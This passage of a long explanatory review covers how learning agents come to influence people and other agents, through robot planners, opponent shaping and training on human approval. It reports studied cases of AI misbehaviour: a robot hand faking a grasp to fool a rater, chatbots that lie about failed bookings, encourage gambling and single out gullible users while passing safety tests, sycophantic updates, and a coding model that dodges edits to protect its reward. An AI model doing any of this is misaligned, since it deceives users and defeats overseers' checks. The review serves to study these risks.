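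A researcher played the human in the physical tests of both tasks. In hide-and-seek, the researcher also followed one of the routes that the seeker already considered possible. These tests show that the planner runs on real robots but provide almost no evidence that it can steer people who have their own plans.

### What the participants knew

| Study | Evidence that people changed what they did | Gain in score | What participants knew |
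|---|---|---|---|
| Tag with RILI | Hid in the upper half more often than with LILI, probably based on two people | 37% more catches | The robot was chasing them |
| Towers with RILI | No clear shift towards the rewarded block | More matches for 10 of 11 people | They should keep to one pattern |
| Overcooked, plates and tomatoes | One example of a person taking the plate | About 50% and 100% | Not the bonus rules |
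| Overcooked, blocking | An example of a person turning to tomatoes, plus the scripted-partner test | About 50% | Not the bonus rules |
| Revealing goals | Only simulated people and a researcher | Fewer extra steps, faster captures | The researcher knew the aim |

The Overcooked players did not know about the bonuses. Tomato soups counted double, so a team could score more while delivering fewer soups. A player who believed all soups were worth the same would have seen that as doing worse. The scores therefore measure how well the agent pursued the researchers' goal, not its partner's understanding of the goal. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent can hinder people by improving their behaviour according to the wrong objective.

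People may also be easier to influence when they don't know it is happening. The drivers who met the same robot car dozens of times learned to ignore it or get around it, but a cook who finds someone blocking the onions has little time to work out why. Researchers could test this by warning half the participants that the agent might try to change their behavior, without telling them its goal.

People's beliefs about their partner could also matter. In *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), participants in a virtual corridor game were told that one of their opponents might be a real person. The researchers had included influence in the rewards of some agents, and people collaborated less successfully with an agent that resisted being influenced. Trust can also depend on how an agent exerts influence. In the lane-merging work of Mun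 and colleagues, people trusted the car significantly more when its planner balanced influence against trust than when it aimed only for influence.

Micah Carroll, a computer scientist at Berkeley who works with one of the Overcooked researchers, told Science News that blocking a fellow cook's path could be seen as coercion. Carroll also said the field had not yet given people a way to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. For instance, someone might accept an agent that argues for tomatoes but not one that blocks access to the onions.

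## Software agents that shape how other agents learn

Researchers could only infer from people's driving what they had learned about the robot cars. Software agents are easier to study because researchers can record every change in an agent's policy and repeat the same encounter thousands of times. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents train in a shared environment, usually each with its own reward. *Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn. The "opponent" can be a partner in a cooperative task.

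When an agent's partner learns, the agent's environment changes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a volleyball player whose teammate becomes more aggressive after hitting the ball well. Going for a ball between them used to win points but now causes a collision, so what the player learned earlier is out of date. The agent can discard old experience, try to predict how its partner will change, or try to steer the change.

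### A game in which both sides learn to do badly

Much of this research uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the first player's reward, then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these rewards, cooperating always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 by cooperating.

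In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves. The well-known strategy *tit-for-tat* starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A player who defects once against it gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting lowers the player's total discounted reward if the discount factor g is above 1/2.

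Ordinary learning agents usually fail to discover this. A *naive learner* adjusts its policy to raise its own reward as though the other agent's policy were fixed. Early in training, neither agent reliably returns cooperation, so defecting earns more. Both then defect more often, which leaves even less cooperation to return.

### Anticipating what the other agent will learn

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA that takes the other agent's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction increases V₁ while θ₂ stays fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take one naive learning step, and increases the V₁ that it expects after that step:

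change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

Here δ and η set the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The first term is the naive update. The second term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. The robot car's planner also had a direct and an indirect term, but its indirect term depended on the driver's immediate reaction.

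In an invented example, agent 1 copies agent 2's last move with probability x and otherwise defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability y. Agent 1 therefore cooperates with probability xy, and the average rewards per round are:

V₁ = −2 − xy + 2y

V₂ = −2 − y + 2xy

If agent 1 is a naive learner, its slope is −y, so it copies less and less, because copying sometimes means cooperating, which lowers its payoff. Agent 2's slope is 2x − 1, so it learns to defect once x is below 1/2. If agent 1 is a LOLA agent, its slope has an extra term, η × (2 − x) × 2. When x, y and η are all 0.5, this term is 1.5 and the total slope is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. Agent 1 then copies more, and once x rises above 1/2, agent 2 learns to cooperate.

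Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents and 50 pairs of naive learners. By the end, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round and the naive pairs averaged −1.98. With these payoffs, the average reward is −2 plus the share of cooperative moves, so LOLA agents cooperated about 94% of the time and naive learners about 2%. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17, which corresponds to 83% cooperation.

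Foerster and colleagues also report an 81.0% probability of tit-for-tat for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. The 20.8% can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, because the average reward for naive learners would then have been about −1.8.

The reward contains only the payoffs of the game. The learning rule has a term for changing what the other agent learns, so someone who checked only the reward would not see that the algorithm is designed to influence that agent.

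LOLA's assumption that its partner is a naive learner can also be wrong. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape their partner without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. In the game of chicken, two players drive at each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game, because each kept going straight to make the other learn to swerve.

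### Treating the partner's training as one long game

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues extended the horizon to the partner's whole training run. Their method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats each episode of the original game as a single step in a larger game:

1. M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode.
2. The two agents play the episode, and M-FOS receives its total reward from it.
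3. The other agent learns from the episode and changes its policy.
4. M-FOS observes the result and chooses a policy for the following episode.

After 100 such steps, the partner starts over. M-FOS trains over many of these runs to maximise its total reward per run. It uses general-purpose optimisation and needs no formula for how the partner learns, although in the prisoner's dilemma it could see the partner's current policy directly.

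Lu and colleagues paired the methods against one another. The cooperation rates below follow from the rewards they report.

| Pair | Reward per round | Share of moves that were cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 each | 2% each |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 each | 91% each |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 and −1.52 | 55% and 63% |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | 40% and 95% |
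| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 and −2.09 | 36% and 82% |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 each | 99% each |

A naive learner earns more with LOLA than with another naive learner, where it would earn only −1.98. With M-FOS, it earns less than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least −2. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates. It then switches repeatedly between defecting and a policy that rewards cooperation just enough to get the learner to cooperate again. The learner changes its policy only a little after each episode, so it is always responding to a policy that M-FOS has already dropped.

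M-FOS also learned a form of extortion that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner follows a fixed policy that keeps its own gain over mutual defection at a set multiple of the other player's. If the multiple is 3 and the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates 5/7 of the time and earns −0.71, while the other player earns −1.57. Cooperating is still the other player's best reply, because defecting would earn it −2.

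Lu and colleagues found this behaviour when they replaced the naive learner with one that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute the best reply to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against this partner. Because the partner had no learning lag to exploit, M-FOS could profit only by making cooperation the partner's best option.

Two M-FOS agents largely settled on tit-for-tat, but this depended on how Lu and colleagues trained them. Each agent first faced naive learners, then gradually met more M-FOS agents. The researchers used this schedule because independent learning in such games is unstable and its outcome depends heavily on where the agents start. The result therefore doesn't show that any two shapers will learn to cooperate.

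Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS on an ordinary task reward, added up over a period in which the partner learns. The reward does not include influence, and the learning rule has no special term for it. By the definition used here, the extortion is emergent, even though the researchers set up the longer game because they wanted shaping. The long-horizon air hockey robot worked on the same principle, but its partner followed a fixed rule and did not learn from rewards.

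### Steering where learning ends up

Kim and colleagues trained an agent on its average reward over an unlimited future, rather than over a finite run such as 100 episodes, so only the behaviour that all the agents finally settle into counts. This is the agent that held out for its preferred concert in Bach or Stravinsky. It predicts how the others' policies will change and looks for a policy of its own that leads them to behaviour that earns it more reward.

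Kim and colleagues also tested their algorithm in simulated sumo wrestling between four-legged robots. The reward was 5 for pushing the opponent out of the ring, plus smaller amounts for approaching the opponent and pushing it away from the centre. Their agent won 60.6% of bouts against LILI and 63.9% against a method that assumes other agents won't change. As in air hockey, better prediction could explain those wins. The concert game is better evidence of influence, because the partner ended up choosing differently. The reward contains no term for influence in either task, but the designers built the algorithm to account for the agent's effect on others' learning.

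Wang and colleagues put influence in the reward. Their robot maximises

(1 − β) × task reward − β × distance between the partner's last two strategies

where β sets how much a steady partner is worth. In a simulated driving task, a fast robot car repeatedly overtook a slower one. If it passed on the left early enough for the other car to react, the other car moved right the next time. Otherwise, the other car cut into whichever lane the robot had last used. The robot learned to pass early on the left every time, and theirs was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions.

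The stability term rewards a partner for being predictable, whatever its habit is. Only the task reward favours a useful habit, so a high β could keep a partner in a bad one. The partners in these tests followed scripted rules, so the study shows that a robot can keep a reactive partner's behaviour stable, but not that it can shape how a partner learns.

### Paying agents to influence each other

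Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded influence directly. Each agent k receives α × e + β × c, where e is its task reward, c is its influence on the others, and α and β are weights. The influence is

c = Σ over other agents j of D[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The first probability describes what agent j is likely to do, given its situation s_j and the action a_k that agent k actually took. The second is a counterfactual average of what j would do across all the actions k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

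Suppose agent k moves half the time and stands still the other half. Agent j goes left 90% of the time when k moves and 10% of the time when k stands still, so j goes left 50% of the time on average. If k moves, the divergence between 90% and 50% is 0.53 bits, and k earns β times that. If j ignored k, the divergence would be 0.

Jaques and colleagues tested this in two games for five agents, who earn one point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't harvest while they clean. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, so picking too many too quickly depletes the supply. The scores are totals for all five agents.

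| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward for influence, estimated from the agent's own model of the others | 392 | 588 |

In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movement that there were apples outside their view. In another test, an agent could collect unlimited apples or first let a companion out of a box. With only the task reward, it never opened the box, but with the influence reward it opened it in 88% of runs.

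The formula measures how much another agent's behaviour changes, not whether the change helps that agent. Locking the box would earn the same reward if it changed the companion's behaviour by the same amount. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways. They argue that messages are safer, since a listener trained only on its task reward can ignore a useless message. Across 100 training set-ups per game, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so listeners would learn to ignore an agent that lied. The researchers warn that this protection may not hold in one-off encounters.

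An agent can also come to dominate others when its objective concerns only itself. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two mechanically linked agents that each tried to keep as much control as possible over their own future. If one agent was stronger, it came to dominate the other, but agents of about equal strength cooperated.

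### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea behind M-FOS to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. The learner updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total reward across them. The shaper's prompt included the last move and how many times each outcome had occurred so far, which let it track changes in the learner.

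| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This version of the prisoner's dilemma uses positive payoffs, and each player gets 1 if both defect. The shaper quickly reduced its cooperation, held it for a while at a level that kept its partner cooperating, then slowly reduced it further. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but hunting a hare alone is safer, the shaper led its partner to the better outcome for both.

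These rewards contain no term for influence either. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it saw more. They gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, but the summary alone was not enough. The shaper's summary also covered earlier episodes, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of its longer memory from that of its longer horizon. An experiment could separate them by giving both agents the same summary and changing only the period over which they add up reward.

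The partner's 0.10 is also surprisingly low, since it could get at least 1 by always defecting. This may be because by the end of training it defects so rarely that it hardly ever sees the benefit. If so, a partner that explored more would be harder to exploit. The experiments used only one small model in games with two choices per player, and the agents couldn't talk to each other.

Shaping can also make language models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard multi-agent training pushed models from several families towards greedy policies. Training with a method called Advantage Alignment instead produced models that cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors and held up against agents trained to exploit them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for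 two agents is

A₁(now) + β × g × (discounted sum of A₁ so far) × A₂(now)

An action's *advantage*, A, is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average action in the same situation. If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive and the formula favours actions that also benefit agent 2. If it has gone badly, the formula favours actions that hurt agent 2. As in LOLA, the influence comes from the algorithm, and the agents' rewards are unchanged.

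### Human partners

None of these studies included a human partner, and the methods would be hard to use on people directly. LOLA needs a formula for how its partner learns. M-FOS trained for the prisoner's dilemma on batches of 4,096 learning runs, each starting with a fresh partner, and a person's learning can't be reset between runs. A robot could train on simulated people first, but it would then learn to shape partners that follow the simulation's learning rule, which real people may not follow.

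Beliefs may be easier to shape, since helper robots can already change what people believe about them. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) has an agent shape what other software agents believe instead of the numbers that define their policies. This improved behaviour in simple games with mixed motives, but results in more complex games with hidden roles depended heavily on how well the researchers tuned the training.

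The closest evidence from people comes from the virtual corridor game described earlier, which measured how well people worked with the agents but not whether the agents changed how people learned.

People may also resist in ways that a naive learner can't. Lu and colleagues point out that a player who realised that an extortioner could change its policy might punish it until it changed. Drivers stopped yielding to the robot car, which suggests that people notice such patterns. Researchers could test whether people resist by having volunteers play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against M-FOS after it had trained on simulated learners. If the volunteers averaged less than −2 per round, M-FOS would have led them to do worse than if they had defected every time.

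## Machines trained on human approval

The reward for the robots described so far depended on results such as speed, blocked shots or plates on a table. For other machines, it depends on a person's opinion of their work. Such a machine can score well by doing the work or by getting the person to believe it has done the work.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

Christiano et al. (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without access to a hand-written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method:

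1. The agent starts by acting at random.
2. A person watches two video clips of it and picks the one closer to the goal.
3. An algorithm fits a *reward model*, a function that best explains the person's choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise that function, and the person compares new clips.

A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 of these choices. The person made them in less than an hour, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of experience. The rest of the time, the reward model provided the feedback instead of the person.

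In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that the person saw the scene from a single angle. From there, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so the person approved of both, and the reward model, which learned from the person's choices, could not learn to tell them apart. Blocking the view also takes far less motor skill than grasping, so trial and error was likely to find it sooner.

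The developers added thick white lines to the scene to help the person judge depth. This stopped this particular trick without changing the learning method. OpenAI's account is a short description and an animation, so it shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

The hand fits the definition of emergent influence awkwardly, because the reward was the person's impression. Nobody wanted to reward a false impression, but a false one earned as much as a true one. The test of holding the person fixed still works. If the person had judged the hand from the side, blocking the view would have earned nothing, so all of that reward came from the mistaken belief.

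The hand's trick doesn't depend on a long horizon, unlike the air hockey robot's influence on its opponent, because the hand benefited as soon as someone judged the clip.

### Chatbots and simulated users

Chatbot companies can collect approval for free from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects of training on this feedback. They simulated all the users with a language model, which played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

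The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations.

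| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a habit such as gambling | Encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or question whether the user should go |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
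| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers also found them in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers counted only one or two of the chatbot's replies in each conversation. Experiments with up to ten replies were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

Williams and colleagues built some of the incentives into their experiments. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a harmful action enjoyed it, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The booking error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying a ticket after an error, which may have made it easier for the chatbot to learn to talk users out of the trip. The results show what training does when people reward the wrong thing, but they cannot show how often real people do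 so.

Presumably few people would approve of a chatbot encouraging their gambling, so the researchers reran the therapy setting, making only some of the users susceptible. These users' background notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

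An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gets a higher average rating by giving honest advice unless more than about 55% of users are susceptible. A chatbot that can tell users apart gains 5 points each time it encourages a susceptible user instead of giving honest advice, however rare such users are. If 2% of users are susceptible, this raises the average rating only from 7.92 to 8.02, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

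The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even without reading that they were gullible. When half the users were susceptible, it learned the harmful behaviour faster if the only clue was their favourite colour than if it was told who was gullible. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with others.

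### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot could still learn it from borderline conversations that got through.

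Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training on user feedback. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before training. This may be because the tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Developers would do better to examine conversations like those used in training, although the language-model judge missed some of the subtler cases in those too.

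The researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. This written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot arrived at its replies, so it is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for this tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

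The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the developer's own account of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, but it does not isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model with only the new reward removed would show how much the clicks contributed.

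OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the users had responded well. The trial measured approval, which the training had also rewarded, so it was a poor way to find out whether the model was winning approval by the wrong means.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But the longer horizon also strengthens the incentive, during training, to favour replies that change what will later satisfy users.

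### Hearts, goodbyes and clarifying questions

A controlled experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence about real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

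| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many. That makes the smaller increase (p = .034) uncertain, but the larger one (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹) is much more likely to remain significant in a test that accounts for repeat users.

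The extra hearts coincided with a more cheerful tone. Users also tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

This experiment shows that approval training can change how real users respond, but the researchers did not measure whether users were misled or harmed. The designers had asked for hearts, so only the method of getting them was unrequested.

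*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor updates from users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, which left the user with more to do. The rate of edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

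Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are "less forgiving" than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but less reassuring for users of a booking service, who may not discover a missing ticket until the day of the flight.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In the paper's experiments, talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated its replies more highly. Training on such ratings therefore rewards replies that can leave people worse at dealing with each other.

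Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training increases agreement with false beliefs. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of each reply to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

where r is the learned reward and β is how strongly training pursues it. If the reward is on average higher for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it, then weak optimisation increases agreement. A model that never agrees with false beliefs to begin with has nothing to amplify.

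Raters' preference for agreeable replies can be slight. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. If we ignore the ties and suppose, for illustration, that the same preference applies to false beliefs, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. A model that starts by agreeing with 20% of false beliefs would then agree with 26% at β = 1, 60% at β = 5 and 90% at β = 10.

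Whether training on approval makes a model more or less agreeable depends on who gives the approval. For invalid moral claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators from five countries, whose choices were collected in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. By the same formula, training on these annotators' choices would slightly reduce agreement with such claims.

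Sycophancy also has sources other than approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase came after the preference stage, when one model was trained further on answers that a program could check, and its score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

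Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models trained only to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every model with further training gave in to such objections more often. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not show that training on approval caused the change.

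These findings weaken the claim that approval training creates sycophancy, but they do not contradict the Meta experiment. Yang and colleagues tested models whose preference stage used fixed pairs of replies, whereas Meta trained its chatbot to win reactions from its own users. Sycophancy could also begin in the text a model learns from and then grow when people reward it.

### Robots that talk

A robot driven by a language model could bring these habits into someone's home. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot equipped with a language model, in several persuasion scenarios. Participants found its voice and gestures particularly effective, though some found its long pauses tiring. The study did not compare models trained in different ways.

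No published study appears to measure whether training on approval makes a robot flatter or persuade people more. The chatbot results are a reason to expect it, particularly if the robot remembers its owner. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But they changed only what the models read, not their training. The chatbot results may also apply less well to robots because owners can often check a robot's work by looking.

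Researchers could test this by running two versions of a language model in the same robot, one trained on users' reactions and the other not. With each version, the robot would do a chore in another room, where the researchers had arranged for it to fail sometimes. If the version trained on reactions more often told its owner that a failed chore was done, approval training would have led the robot to mislead people with words, as the hand in front of the camera did visually.

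## When reward maximisation produces influence and when it does not

The same learning method taught an air hockey arm to shift its opponent's aim but produced no influence when a fast car had to pass a slower one. Five conditions explain such differences. A robot with an ordinary task reward can be expected to influence its partner when:

1. the best reward it can get depends on what the partner does
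2. the partner responds to what the robot does
3. the horizon covers both the robot's action and the response
4. the robot can discover the link between them, or its designers have built that link into its model
5. the response is worth more than it costs to bring about.

All but the condition about discovery fit into one inequality. Influence pays when

cost < g^k × p × gain

The cost is the reward the robot gives up, and k is the number of steps before the response begins. p is the amount by which the robot's action raises the probability of the response, and the gain is what the response is worth from then on.

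In the corridor, holding its ground reduces the robot's reward by 1, and a person who waits adds 2 a day, or 2/(1 − g) in total from the day the waiting starts. If the person is certain to wait from the second day, the inequality gives g > 1/3, as before. At g = 0.9 the total is 20, or 18 when discounted to the first day, so the robot does better by holding its ground once if the chance that the person gives in is above 1/18, or about 6%. With a long horizon, a robot can therefore increase its reward by holding its ground even when few people give in.

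The robot gained nothing from influence in the passing task, because it could always do equally well by taking the free lane. But in air hockey, the robot could earn more reward when its opponent aimed left.

If the partner does not respond, p is zero. The Overcooked agent that tracked its partner's strategy had no advantage when that partner was a scripted cook who fetched onions whatever the agent did. Influence requires only that the partner react, so Sagheb and colleagues are stricter than necessary when they restrict it to settings where each side's actions affect the other's reward. The air hockey opponent, for example, followed a fixed rule and had no reward.

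The version of the air hockey robot that counted reward from one shot at a time never shifted its opponent's aim, because the benefit came in later shots. A short horizon can be enough if the person responds quickly. For example, the simulated hand that blocked the camera's view benefited at the next human judgement.

A learning robot may not discover a response that would increase its reward. In the task where a robot had to learn another agent's messages, it found the useful detour but abandoned it before the detour increased its reward. A planner doesn't have this problem, because its designers supply a model of how people respond. But the model can be wrong, as it was for the robot cars once drivers stopped giving way.

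Reward maximisation also doesn't produce influence when influencing the person would lower the robot's total reward. The plate-carrying robot earned more reward by pretending that carrying was hard, but it would have earned less by pretending if its reward had also penalised the person's effort.

### A causal test for the incentive

Designers can check some of these conditions before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here, the robot's total reward) and other features of the world. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe when it decides, and all other arrows show that one thing directly affects another.

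For the corridor, suppose the robot decides only what to do on the first day. After that it follows a fixed rule, going through if the person waits and giving way otherwise. Two routes then lead from its decision to its reward:

- first-day choice → total reward
- first-day choice → person's habit → total reward

The direct route carries the point that the robot loses in the standoff, and the route through the person's habit carries the later gain.

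Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its decision could change its expected utility by affecting that variable alone. The test compares the robot's total under its best choice with what that choice would earn if the person had the habit that the other choice would have produced. At g = 0.9, the robot holds its ground and earns 27, but it would earn only 9 if the person's habit stayed the same, so it has an incentive to control the habit.

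At g = 0.2 the robot's best choice is to give way, which earns 1.25. If the person began to wait anyway, as they would after a standoff, the robot would earn 1.75. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive here too, although its best policy does not try to change the person's behaviour. The test shows whether control would be useful, but not whether the benefit would outweigh the reward lost in gaining it.

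Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. If the corridor robot's training counted only the first day's reward, no arrow would run from the person's later habit to the reward, so the robot would have no incentive to change the habit, whatever numbers were chosen.

However, a path does not guarantee an incentive. The passing task had a path from the robot's lane through the other car's next lane to the reward, but no incentive.

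The test also separates influence from side effects. If a noisy motor leads the person in the corridor to wear headphones, no arrow runs from the headphones to the robot's reward, so the robot has no incentive to make the person wear them. The scripted cook is the opposite case. The agent would have earned more reward if the cook had fetched tomatoes, but it could not make the cook do so. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the cook's choice has *value of control* but creates no *instrumental control incentive*.

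One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and the opinions affect what users click, so the system may learn to show polarising posts that make users more predictable.

The method depends on drawing the right arrows, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues add that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. This is a serious limitation for robots that meet the same people repeatedly.

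### The wider claim about power

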